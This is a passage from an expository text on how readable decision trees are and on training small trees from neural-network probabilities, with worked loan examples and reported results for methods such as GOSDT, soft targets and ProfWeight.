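The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the first split in the paper's tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. It is hard to see how participants could have used that tree to answer the questions. The study therefore adds little to the evidence that people can follow trees, even though it had more participants than most.

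### What experts have found in trees

None of these experiments tested credit officers or doctors at their own work. The little evidence from such experts concerns spotting mistakes, which the larger studies hardly examine.

Bastani and colleagues discussed their diabetes tree with a physician. One branch classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, and suggested that they were signs of a recent visit to a doctor, who might have recommended preventive treatment. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no previous visits had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. A hospital that relied on the model might have withdrawn help from people who needed it.

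A ranking of the forest's most influential features would not have exposed the problem, because none of the features on that branch was in the top 40. They mattered only for older patients with high cholesterol, and a tree shows that kind of condition directly. A hospital using the tree could also have removed the branch, which it could not have done with the forest.

*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes sessions in which two domain experts explored a random forest through several linked displays. Both found the tree display more familiar and easier to understand than the others, and used it extensively to check their findings. They were less confident explaining why the model misclassified cases, since several features were involved. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but like the physician, they used trees to test ideas against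 what they already knew.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant's monthly income is greater than their spending. An ordinary tree cannot compare two columns, so it has to approximate the rule in steps. If spending ranges from €0 to €4,000, the tree could use seven questions to sort applicants into eight €500 bands, then ask one question about income in each band. This tree has 15 questions, 16 leaves, a depth of four and only two features, so it looks small on every measure.

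Anyone can follow an applicant through a tree that approximates "income is greater than spending" with 16 separate rules. Stating the overall rule is harder, because the reader has to notice that the income thresholds rise with the spending bands. Even then, the overall rule describes the tree only approximately, since the tree gives wrong answers near the steps in its boundary. Adding a column for income minus spending would reduce the tree to one question, whether the difference is positive.

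A tree over image pixels has a different problem. It might test whether pixel 412 is brighter than 0.3, and a reader could follow every such rule to a leaf without knowing whether any of them was sensible. The Ms. Pac-Man tree is similar, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, because a network computes its 16 features from the screen and none of them has a name. Their tree for landing a simulated spacecraft instead tests vertical speed and rotation. A reader can see that it fires the main engine when the craft falls too fast, and can judge whether that is a good idea. Testing recognisable parts of an image would make the pixel tree more readable in the same way, without making it shorter.

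Schaaf and colleagues conclude that low complexity in a decision tree is not the same as comprehensibility. They trained networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using a public data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, and extracted trees from the networks. One tree tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. Another has an average path length of 6.1, and they prefer it because it shows which combinations of features lead to each answer.

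By the definition used here, though, the one-question tree is readable. A person can learn it in seconds, and an expert who knows of a poisonous mushroom without a smell can see at once where it fails. But an expert can learn very little from it. That matters a lot if the tree is supposed to explain a network. It matters less if someone just needs a rule to use, when the first question is whether the rule is accurate enough to be safe. Schaaf and colleagues reached their view by inspecting the trees themselves, and called for studies with users, including domain experts.

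A tree with 100 leaves has 99 questions, but if it is well balanced, no case needs more than seven of them, so a clerk could use it easily. A validator could check it one branch at a time in under two hours, at perhaps a minute per leaf, though nobody would remember the whole rule afterwards. The validator might also have to start again when the bank retrains the model, since small changes in the data can produce a different tree. The tree's size causes the most difficulty when someone needs to predict the effect of a change. To tell a refused borrower the smallest change that would help, someone would have to compare the borrower's path with every leaf that ends in approval.

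### Which size limits have evidence

The experiments support keeping paths short. They also show that people with technical training can answer most questions about a tree with 16 leaves, but that the general public makes substantial errors with ten leaves when the tree is written in sentences. The experiments don't establish a depth at which a tree stops being readable. Piltaver and colleagues tested paths of up to seven questions, but their trees had no more than 11 leaves, so their results cannot show how well people would read a balanced tree of depth seven, which has 128 leaves.

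Many of the limits used to keep trees readable are conventions. The streaming-video developers in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) follow the principle that fewer layers are better, and include it in their instructions to a language model that revises trees. *Comprehensive decision tree models in bioinformatics* limited only the size of the drawn tree, and tested this limit on 40 data sets. Upadhya and Cohen allow at most three branches per question in their multi-way trees to keep them interpretable. These choices are reasonable, but a tree that fits on a page may still be too complicated for its reader.

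Some limits on tree size apply only to the printed figure. Qian and colleagues printed their trees to a depth of three to make them legible, but measured performance on the full trees. A reader therefore sees only part of each model, and the reported accuracy is for the full tree, not the part that was made legible.

A better approach is to measure how well readers understand a tree and adjust it to them. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* does this with a model of users' comprehension, and reports significantly better understanding on data about Crohn's disease. Few organisations will build such a model, but any organisation could give a draft tree to five of its staff and count the mistakes they make in reading it.

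So far, the evidence that people can read a whole tree extends only to a depth of about four, and it comes mostly from students. A tree of depth six can have 64 leaves, four times as many as the largest tree in the experiments that reported accuracy. Biehler and colleagues recovered 32% of the network's lead on Connect-4 with a tree limited to a depth of 12. A person could follow any one path through that tree, but it could have as many as 4,096 leaves.

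## Where a small tree loses accuracy

On Connect-4, the plain tree of depth 12 was 10.1 points less accurate than the network, and a tree small enough to read in full would probably have been further behind. Whether a teacher can win back any of this accuracy depends on why the tree lost it. There are three possible reasons:

- approximation error: no tree of the permitted size fits the problem well
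- estimation error: the training data are too few or too noisy to show which tree is best
- search error: the data do show it, but the algorithm misses it.

Four error rates, all on new cases, make this exact. Let e₀ be the lowest rate that any model could reach and e₁ the rate of the best tree of the permitted size. Let e₂ be the rate of the tree of that size that fits the actual training rows best, and e₃ the rate of the tree that CART grows from those rows. Then

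e₃ − e₀ = (e₁ − e₀) + (e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂),

where the brackets hold the approximation, estimation and search errors, in that order. The lowest rate e₀ is rarely zero, because cases with identical features can have different outcomes, like applicants 3 and 4 in the loan table. Search error can be negative, because a tree that fits the training rows slightly worse sometimes does better on new ones.

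At a fixed size, a teacher can reduce only estimation and search errors, because the approximation error e₁ is already defined for unlimited data and a perfect search. On Connect-4, the student tree beat the plain tree by 3.26 points at the same maximum depth, so estimation and search errors must account for at least that much of the plain tree's lost accuracy. The other 6.84 points could be any mixture of the three errors.

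### A boundary that a tree can only approximate

The earlier tree for "income is greater than spending" had 16 leaves and still made mistakes near the boundary. To work out how many, we scale income (y) and spending (x) to run from 0 to 1 and assume that cases are spread evenly over the unit square. The correct answer is "yes" above the diagonal y = x and "no" below it. A single neural network unit can compute y − x, but a tree can only make vertical and horizontal cuts.

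A tree can divide the square into n vertical strips, each 1/n wide. In each strip, it makes one horizontal cut where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, and predicts "yes" above the cut. The tree is wrong in two triangles per strip, between the cut and the diagonal. Each triangle is 1/(2n) wide and 1/(2n) high, so its area is 1/(8n²), and the 2n triangles add up to an error of 1/(4n). The tree has 2n leaves, so halving the error means doubling the number of leaves. With 16 leaves the error is 3.1%, and with 64 leaves it is 0.8%.

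No other arrangement of the same number of leaves has a lower error than the strips. Every leaf is a rectangle, so a leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal of width w also contains the whole w × w square around it. The diagonal cuts this square in half, so whichever answer the leaf gives, it is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths of all these stretches add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A tree with L leaves therefore has an error of at least 1/(2L), which the strips achieve. Even with a perfect teacher and unlimited data, a 16-leaf tree has an error of at least 3.1%.

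The loss can be much larger when many features each matter a little. Suppose the target is the sum of ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The usual score for predicting a number is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Each feature contributes a tenth of the variance. At best, a question halves one feature's range, which removes three-quarters of that feature's variance, or 7.5% of the total. A tree of depth four therefore has an R² of at most 0.30, and one of depth six at most 0.45, even though the correct rule is just to add the ten features.

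### When a shallow tree exists at all

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a shallow tree can come close to a given yes/no rule. They fix the kind of question that the tree may ask and then consider every possible distribution of cases. For simple kinds of question, including thresholds on single features, they prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

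1. Under some distributions, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the rule, however deep it is.
2. Under every distribution, some tree gets as close as anyone wants, but the accuracy wanted does not determine how deep that tree must be. The depth also depends on where the cases lie, and it has no upper limit.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Surprisingly, no case lies between the last two. Bressan and colleagues show that if the depth a rule needs is guaranteed to grow only slowly with the accuracy wanted, whatever the distribution, then a fixed depth is enough for every accuracy.

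A tree that must decide whether points lie inside a disk illustrates the three cases. If the tree can only ask about horizontal position, it fails because it cannot tell apart two points that lie one above the other, even when only one is inside the disk. If it can make straight cuts in any direction, it can follow the disk's edge as closely as necessary, but it needs more and more cuts as the points crowd towards the edge. If no points fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, the sides of a polygon can fit within that ring, and a tree with enough cuts to form those sides is always right.

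The diagonal is not among their examples, but it belongs to the second case by the same reasoning. The 16-leaf income tree, with its €500 bands, is right for about 97% of applicants if incomes and spending are spread evenly from €0 to €4,000. If everyone's income is within €50 of their spending, the tree is right only about 55% of the time, and no other 16-leaf tree would do much better. If everyone's income differs from their spending by more than €250, the same tree makes no mistakes. How much accuracy a small tree loses therefore depends on both the boundary's shape and how many people are close to it.

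The theorem concerns only whether a suitable tree exists. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data or computation it would take to find one.

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, January 2026) studies how well a network with one hidden layer can imitate a tree, which is the reverse problem, so it is not evidence that small trees lose accuracy. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Kumar proves that such a network cannot reproduce the jump exactly while its complexity, by a measure related to the size of its weights, stays finite. The difficulty disappears if the network's score only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off, as in classification.

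### Too few rows in each leaf

Each level of a balanced tree halves the number of rows in a node. If a lender has 960 past loans, a tree of depth six has 64 leaves with 15 loans in each. At depth ten, there are more leaves than loans.

Suppose 40% of applicants who reach a certain leaf default, so the leaf should predict repayment. If the leaf has 15 training loans, there is a 21% chance that eight or more of them defaulted. The leaf then predicts default and is wrong for 60% of future applicants instead of 40%. With 150 training loans, the chance of this mistake is under 1%.

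Having few rows also makes the choice of cuts less reliable. Near the bottom of the tree, CART compares every possible cut in every column using a few dozen rows, and with so many candidates, a useless cut can easily score best by luck. In a network, every row can influence every weight, so the network may learn a pattern that each branch of a tree has too few rows to detect.

A teacher network can reduce this kind of error by labelling extra rows, so that hundreds reach the leaf instead of 15. It can also supply probabilities instead of yes/no labels. If it gives each of the 15 applicants a probability of default near 0.4, the average will be near 0.4 too, whereas 15 yes/no outcomes can easily average more than 0.5. Both remedies depend on the network's estimates being accurate. The network learned from the same 960 loans, and if its estimate of the default rate is wrong, extra rows will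 make the tree reproduce that error more closely.

### A pattern that CART cannot see

Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features, A and B, is true, and all four combinations are equally common. This rule is called exclusive-or. A tree of depth two classifies every case correctly by splitting on A and then on B.

Splitting on A or B first doesn't reduce Gini impurity, so CART gives neither split a positive score. Half of all cases are positive, which makes the initial impurity 0.5. Splitting on A produces two groups that are also half positive, because the positive cases are those where B is false if A is true, and those where B is true if A is false. Both groups therefore have an impurity of 0.5, and the same is true of splitting on B.

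If the data also has 18 irrelevant features, some will match the outcome slightly by chance in a finite sample. If one of them is true in half the rows and agrees with the outcome in 51%, splitting on it lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.4998, which may be enough for CART to choose it. A and B will also show small gains by chance, but on average these will be no larger than those of the irrelevant features. CART therefore has about a one in ten chance of starting with A or B. If it starts with any other feature and is limited to two splits in a row, its tree will be no better than guessing.

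Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) prove how general this is in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*. They assume independent yes/no features that are each true half the time, code them as 1 and −1, and write the rule to be learned as a sum of products. The result depends on whether the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. A + B + ABC meets this condition, since A, B and C are added one at a time. Exclusive-or fails it because, apart from its sign, it is the single product AB, which adds two features at once.

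If a rule fails the condition, the number of rows CART needs grows exponentially with the number of features. If the rule meets the condition and its coefficients do not cancel out, the number of rows grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A search for the best tree overall needs only logarithmic growth in both cases. Random forests have the same weakness as CART because they grow their trees in the same greedy way.

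More rows do not help CART learn exclusive-or unless there are exponentially many. As the sample grows, the chance gains of the irrelevant features shrink, but so do those of A and B. Replacing the labels with the teacher's probabilities does not help either, because CART's choice of split depends on the average target in each group, and accurate probabilities have the same averages as the labels. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn exclusive-or from a number of rows roughly proportional to the number of features. A teacher could therefore learn the rule perfectly, and a student tree that CART grows from its predictions could still miss it.

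The perfect balance in this example is rare, and Tan and colleagues think it unlikely that their assumptions describe any real data set. If A is true in 60% of cases instead of half, a question about B lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.48, and CART finds the rule easily. Approximate balance is more realistic. In the rule αA + B + ABC, the number α measures how much A matters on its own. CART needs at least on the order of 1/α² rows, so making α ten times smaller raises that minimum a hundredfold. A teacher that labels extra rows could well help here, because CART has a weak signal to find.

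### Searching for the best tree

An algorithm that compares whole trees would not miss exclusive-or, but it would have a huge number of trees to compare. A tree of depth four has 15 places for questions, and with 50 yes/no features there are 50¹⁵, or about 3 × 10²⁵, ways to fill them. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set. Recent algorithms can often find it anyway by proving that they can skip most of the trees.

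*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the best known, GOSDT. It scores each tree by adding a penalty λ for each leaf to the share of training rows the tree gets wrong, and looks for the tree with the lowest score. The eight loan applicants illustrate how it can do this without examining most trees. With λ = 0.05, a tree with no questions predicts repayment for everyone, gets three of the eight wrong, and scores 0.375 + 0.05 = 0.425. The tree that asks only about debt gets one wrong and scores 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.225. Every tree gets applicant 3 or applicant 4 wrong, and any tree with a question has at least two leaves, so no such tree can score below 0.125 + 0.10. The debt tree reaches this minimum, so it is optimal and GOSDT can skip the rest.

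On larger tables, GOSDT applies the same reasoning to each group of rows a question could create. It keeps a lower bound on the objective value of the best subtree for that group and an upper bound from the best subtree found so far. If the lower bounds for the two sides of a question add up to more than the objective value of a complete tree it already has, it discards every tree that starts with that question. It also saves its results, so it solves a group only once when different paths lead to the same rows, as "high debt, then no late payments" and "no late payments, then high debt" do. The search ends when the bounds for the whole table meet, which proves that no tree has a lower objective value. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) extends the method to trees that predict numbers.

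Numeric columns make the search much harder because every possible threshold counts as a separate yes/no feature. Most programs therefore consider only some thresholds, and they prove a tree optimal only among trees that use those thresholds. Lin and colleagues give a small data set where one common way of limiting the thresholds lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of optimal trees with CART, covering 109 real data sets with two classes. Both methods received the same yes/no features, and the researchers tuned the size of both kinds of tree. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit did very slightly better than optimal trees of depth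 five, but its trees were five times as large.

Part of the gain comes from maximising accuracy directly, which an optimal search can do. CART needs an impurity measure such as Gini because it evaluates one question at a time, and a good first question may not correct any predictions by itself. When van der Linden and colleagues made an optimal search minimise Gini impurity instead, its trees were significantly less accurate on new cases.

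They also isolated search error with artificial data. They generated plenty of rows with noise-free labels from random trees of depth three, so that a small tree could fit them perfectly. The optimal search reached 100% accuracy with eight leaves. CART with a depth limit stopped improving at about 98%, however many rows it had, and it did not recover the original tree even when allowed four levels. Extra rows eventually stopped changing which questions CART chose, so having the teacher label more examples may not be enough to improve a student tree.

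Untuned optimal trees overfitted small samples from three large data sets and did worse than depth-limited CART, a case of negative search error. Choosing the tree size by cross-validation removed the problem. Optimal search can also be slow. On artificial data with 100,000 rows, finding the best tree of depth four took seconds with 50 yes/no features and more than two hours with 300.

Other comparisons are less consistent. On 24 data sets in *Literati*, CART trees of depth four averaged 82.7% accuracy on the training rows, and the best optimal search with ordinary questions reached 87.3%. On new cases, with each method tuned and limited to 15 minutes of training, CART scored 87.6% and six earlier optimal methods scored between 83.7% and 89.6%. The two weakest of the six did worse than CART. In the separate training runs, one of them often ran out of memory, and the other became less accurate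 as trees got deeper and it could not finish in time.

A student tree that beats a plain CART tree by one or two points has therefore gained no more than a better search might achieve without a network. At depths of three to five, trying an optimal search first takes little computation. On Connect-4 the student's gain was larger than these averages, but that result comes from one data set and a tree of depth 12, where an exhaustive search would be impractical.

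### Letting a teacher guide the search

A teacher can reduce search error if it changes how the algorithm searches. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), McTavish, Zhong and colleagues use a boosted tree ensemble to guess where GOSDT and similar programs can skip parts of the search. The student still learns from the original labels.

The algorithm collects every threshold that the ensemble uses. It then removes the least important one, retrains the ensemble on the rest, and repeats these two steps until the ensemble's training accuracy drops. The search for a single tree considers only the thresholds that remain. The algorithm also guesses a limit on the tree's depth.

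The third guess is a lower bound for each group of rows. The algorithm assumes that no subtree will make fewer mistakes on a group than the ensemble does. If a group holds 200 of 1,000 training rows and the ensemble misclassifies ten of the 200, the guessed lower bound is 10/1,000 + λ. Once the search finds a subtree whose objective is no higher than this, it moves on to the next group. A network could supply this guess as well, since it requires only predictions, but it has no thresholds to supply directly.

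McTavish and colleagues report that these guesses cut running time by several orders of magnitude, and that in many cases the resulting trees were as accurate as the ensemble. They also prove that guessing thresholds produces a tree whose combined penalty for mistakes and leaves is no higher than that of any single tree that makes the same predictions as the reduced ensemble.

That guarantee is less useful the larger the smallest such tree has to be. By one theoretical measure of complexity, a single tree of depth 11 is sure to be as flexible as an ensemble of ten trees of depth three, and a tree of depth 15 is sure to be as flexible as an ensemble of 100. McTavish and colleagues call these depths conservative and used depths between two and five in their experiments. A better search finds the best small tree sooner but does not improve that tree's accuracy.

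### Whether readable models must lose accuracy

Rudin and colleagues argue that a readable model need not be less accurate. Over a whole project it may even be more accurate, because people can use it to correct the data, as in the New York grid project. They also argue that on a fixed table where every column is meaningful, most methods perform about equally well, and logistic regression is often hard to beat.

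Rudin and colleagues explain this with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within some small margin of the lowest achievable. Leo Breiman suggested that this set is large for many problems. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others showing that a large set is more likely to include simple models.

Noise in the data strengthens this argument. If a share ρ of the recorded outcomes is wrong at random, a model that predicts the true outcomes with accuracy a will match a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a of the recorded ones, so differences in accuracy between models are multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of outcomes wrong, a ten-point difference is measured as six, and more models fall within any given margin of the best. A flexible model may also fit the noise. When van der Linden and colleagues flipped many of the training labels in their artificial data, CART trees without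 a depth limit did worse on new cases than small trees.

But a large Rashomon set does not have to include a small tree. For the diagonal boundary, infinitely many curves stay close to the line, and each gives a nearly perfect model. The best tree with 16 leaves is still wrong 3.1% of the time, so it is outside the set if the margin is smaller than that. Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model smaller nearly always loses some accuracy, especially when it ends up tiny. As a rule of thumb, they recommend trees for fairly clean tables with complicated interactions, especially between categories. For continuous data with simpler interactions, they suggest generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and add up the results.

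In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable models on 216 real data sets. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 of the data sets and seven methods for classification on the other 79, with some methods in both groups. They tuned each method and limited decision trees to a depth of six.

There was a clear ranking for predicting numbers, with the explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, in first place. Next came a middle group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and then a bottom group that included decision trees and plain linear regression. The ten-feature sum suggests that trees did worse partly because they need a separate question for each small effect, repeated on every branch, while additive models and formulas can add up many such effects directly.

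For classification, the methods had no stable ranking. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the results for the others overlapped, and no measured property of a data set reliably predicted which method would do best. GOSDT was slightly less accurate than ordinary trees, but its trees had far fewer questions. This is compatible with the results of van der Linden and colleagues, who compared trees with equal depth limits, where a better search improves accuracy. Billa and colleagues let tree size vary between methods, and the better search mostly made the trees smaller.

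Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with each other, so their results cannot show how much accuracy such models lose against black boxes. The results do show that the choice of readable model matters, at least for predicting numbers. If an additive model were nearly as accurate as a network on some tabular dataset, that would support Rudin and colleagues, but a bank that needs a tree could still lose a lot of accuracy.

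Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from 4,000 people's answers to a survey of American households, using 15,000 features. A single tree with four leaves, based on answers such as the spouse's years of education and the class people said they belonged to, had an R² of 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees reached 0.55, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. Their method picked ten rules from the ensemble, shortened many of them, and gave each a weight. Those ten rules reached 0.50, recovering 81% of the ensemble's improvement over the tree.

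A readable model nearly matched the ensemble here, while a small tree scored far below it. The comparison somewhat understates how well trees can do, because a tree with ten leaves would probably have scored more than 0.28. The figures also don't show how much of the tree's loss was approximation error. Estimation error could be large too, because there were nearly four times as many features as people.

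The ten rules also differ from a tree in that one household can satisfy several of them at once, and its predicted income is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. If every combination of the ten were possible, a single tree would need 1,024 leaves to reproduce all the predictions. An organisation that can use a short list of weighted rules may therefore lose little accuracy on such data. If its payment system or staff can only follow a single path to an answer, it has to accept a larger tree or a less accurate one.

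## Training the tree on the network's probabilities

CART normally learns from hard labels, which are recorded outcomes such as "defaulted" or "repaid". An organisation that needs a small tree can instead train CART on soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for those outcomes. An applicant who repaid might then appear in the training data as "70% likely to default". The features and the form of the finished tree stay the same.

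### How CART learns from probabilities

The basic method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the features and the hard labels.
2. Run the network on the training rows and record its probability for every class. With three classes, each row gets three numbers that add up to 1.
3. Fit one regression tree to these numbers, with one output per class. Each leaf then holds the average probabilities of its rows.
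4. To classify a new case, follow it to a leaf and answer with the class that has the largest average.

A regression tree chooses questions by variance instead of Gini impurity. On hard labels with two classes, the two measures choose the same questions, and this also holds for more classes. Suppose each label becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the recorded class, a format known as one-hot. In a group where class k has share pₖ, the numbers in position k have variance pₖ(1 − pₖ). Adding up over the classes gives

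Σpₖ(1 − pₖ) = Σpₖ − Σpₖ² = 1 − Σpₖ²,

which is Gini impurity. A regression tree fitted to one-hot labels therefore asks the same questions as ordinary CART, and soft targets extend the method to values between 0 and 1.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, keep Gini impurity but calculate it from the average soft target in each group. This ranks the questions in the same order as a regression tree's score, because the two scores differ by the same amount for every question. The difference is that Li and colleagues stop splitting a group once the teacher's most likely class is the same for every row in it. A regression tree without that rule can keep separating rows where the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.9 from rows where it gives 0.8, although both lead to the same answer.

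*MotherTree* uses the teacher's probabilities indirectly, by drawing a hard label at random from them for each training row and adding these rows to the original data. The paper's reason is that CART cannot use soft labels directly because it does not learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that networks use. However, a regression tree can use them directly, which avoids the extra noise of the random draw.

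### A teacher that changes the first question

To see what soft targets can do, suppose a network gives the eight loan applicants these probabilities of default. The network also uses columns that the table leaves out, so it can give applicants 1 and 2 different probabilities.

| Applicant | High debt (D) | Late payments (L) | Default (y) | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
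| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The variance of the probabilities is 0.097 before any question. A question about debt puts 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in one group and 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other, and the average variance falls only to 0.091. A question about late payments separates the four highest values from the four lowest, and the average falls to 0.007. So the student tree uses the question about late payments, whereas the plain tree used the one about debt. The student tree's two leaves give default probabilities of 0.775 and 0.175.

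The student predicts five of the eight recorded outcomes correctly, and the plain tree predicts seven. But accuracy on new applicants is what matters. If the network's probabilities are correct for people like these eight, the student will be right 80% of the time and the plain tree 57.5%. If the shares in the table are correct instead, the student will be right 62.5% of the time and the plain tree 87.5%. The lender can't tell from these eight rows which is correct, so it has to test both trees on other applicants whose outcomes it knows.

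Even perfect probabilities do not always put a threshold in the best place. *Policy-Oriented Binary Classification* (2025) studies a single question on one numerical feature x. CART chooses the threshold s that minimises

F(s) · Var(η | x ≤ s) + (1 − F(s)) · Var(η | x > s),

where η is the probability and F(s) is the share of rows at or below s. At the best threshold, η lies exactly halfway between the averages of the two groups. If those averages are 0.1 and 0.6, the cut falls where the probability of default is 0.35. A lender that wants to refuse only people above 0.5 would then also refuse everyone between 0.35 and 0.5. Ordinary CART has the same fault, so soft targets do not cause it, but they do not cure it either.

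### Variations on the targets

Researchers have changed the targets in several ways. One is to soften them with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

With logits of 2 and 0, the probability of default is 0.88 at T = 1. At T = 5, the value Biehler and colleagues use, it is 0.60. As T grows, the probabilities of all K classes approach 1/K and the information in them disappears. Some methods vary T from row to row. One that Biehler and colleagues describe raises T where the teacher is confident, while *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* raises it where the teacher is unsure.

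Another variation mixes the recorded outcome back in:

target = α · hard label + (1 − α) · soft target.

At α = 1 this is ordinary CART. In the loan example, the tree uses the question about debt again once α exceeds 0.47. Li and colleagues searched for the best α on ten data sets. It was about 0.1 or less on four of the five two-class data sets, but 0.9 on a set of letter images with 26 classes. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper with the same main title, suggest that when there are more classes, the teacher's probabilities contain more errors and those errors do more harm.

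Probability shift changes only the rows that the network gets wrong, by swapping the probabilities of the true class and the predicted class. The network is wrong about applicants 3, 5 and 6, so their default probabilities become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The average variance is then 0.041 for debt and 0.069 for late payments, so the tree splits on debt again. The swap is useful if the network's estimate was wrong. But an applicant with a true default probability of 0.7 still has a 30% chance of repaying, and if they do, the swap replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one.

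Liu and colleagues train the tree on the network's logits and apply softmax to the averages in each leaf, because very small probabilities nearly vanish in training. In their example, a network assigns an image probabilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, 10⁻⁶ for cow and 10⁻⁹ for car. The last two probabilities are both practically zero, but their logits differ by 6.9.

For a small tree, this can be a drawback. Moving from an even chance to 90% changes the difference between two logits by only 2.2, so CART may use a question to separate very unlikely cases from extremely unlikely ones. Averaging logits can also change a leaf's prediction. Suppose a leaf holds one applicant with a default probability of 0.999 and four with 0.3. The average probability is 0.44, so the leaf should predict repayment. The average logits correspond to a probability of 0.67, so a tree trained on logits predicts default.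 A temperature of 5 also changes the prediction to default, by raising the average probability to 0.53.

### An early test on images and board games

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested logit matching on two public data sets, MNIST and Connect-4. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features and ten classes. They trained on 55,000 images and tested on 10,000, and their teacher, an image-recognition network, was 99.25% accurate. For Connect-4, they trained on 57,557 positions and tested on 10,000, and the teacher was 86.62% accurate. At each depth from 6 to 10, they grew one student tree and two plain trees, one using Gini impurity and the other using entropy, a similar measure. The table gives the better plain tree at each depth.

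| Depth | MNIST, plain | MNIST, student | Connect-4, plain | Connect-4, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.5% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| 7 | 75.3% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 85.1% | 69.7% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

The student was more accurate than the plain trees in every comparison. Liu and colleagues put the gain at about 1 to 5 percentage points, but the upper end comes from comparing the student with the weaker plain tree. Compared with the better plain tree, the gain is 0.8 to 3.2 points. At depth 10, the student recovered only 14% of the teacher's lead on MNIST and 18% on Connect-4.

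Some of the differences may be noise, since the paper gives a single figure for each tree. On Connect-4, the better plain tree loses 1.7 points between depths 7 and 8 and then gains 2.2, and the student's largest lead is at depth 8. The first player wins in 65.8% of the positions, so always predicting a first-player win would come within three points of the plain tree of depth 6. These early results on two data sets show a fairly consistent gain, but they are limited evidence of how large it would be on other data.

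Li and colleagues used tree ensembles as teachers on ten tables, including Connect-4, and report some larger gains. Their student trees were more accurate than plain trees on all ten tables, by more than four points on about half, and had fewer questions on nine. On Adult, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.2%, while the number of nodes (questions and leaves) fell from 7,869 to 2,286.

However, the trees were neither pruned nor limited in depth, so the plain trees could overfit. On the German credit data, where 70% of borrowers are good risks, the plain tree was 68.4% accurate, which is worse than approving everyone. Pruning alone might have closed much of the gap between the plain trees and those trained with a teacher. On MNIST, using networks as teachers raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

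### Weighting the rows instead

A teacher can also change how much each row counts without changing its recorded outcome. CART handles this easily because it can add up weights instead of counting rows.

*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProfWeight, which attaches probes to the hidden layers of a trained network. Each probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the class from one layer's outputs while the network stays fixed. Even the early probes give the true class a high probability in easy cases, but in hard cases only the last probes do, or none.

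ProfWeight trains a plain tree and keeps only the probes that are more accurate than it, by a margin that the user can set. Each row's weight is the average probability that the m remaining probes give to its recorded class:

wᵢ = (1/m) Σ Pᵤ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

CART then grows a new tree on the weighted rows. Easy cases count for more, and cases that are nearly impossible for the network count for little. This is meant to keep a small tree from using questions on hard cases that it would still get wrong. Using hidden layers matters because the final layer of a very accurate network puts nearly all the probability on one class for almost every training row, which would make the weights nearly equal.

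The main test on a decision tree used data from a chip factory. Engineers wanted to predict whether an etching process would remove too little, too much, or an acceptable amount of metal from a wafer. They had 5,104 measurements for each of 100,023 wafers. The researchers trained on the earliest 70% of the wafers and tested on the most recent 30%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain CART tree | 74.3% |
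| CART on soft targets, best of ten temperatures | 75.6% |
| CART weighted by the network's final layer | 77.1% |
| CART with ProfWeight | 87.3% |
| Network | 91.2% |

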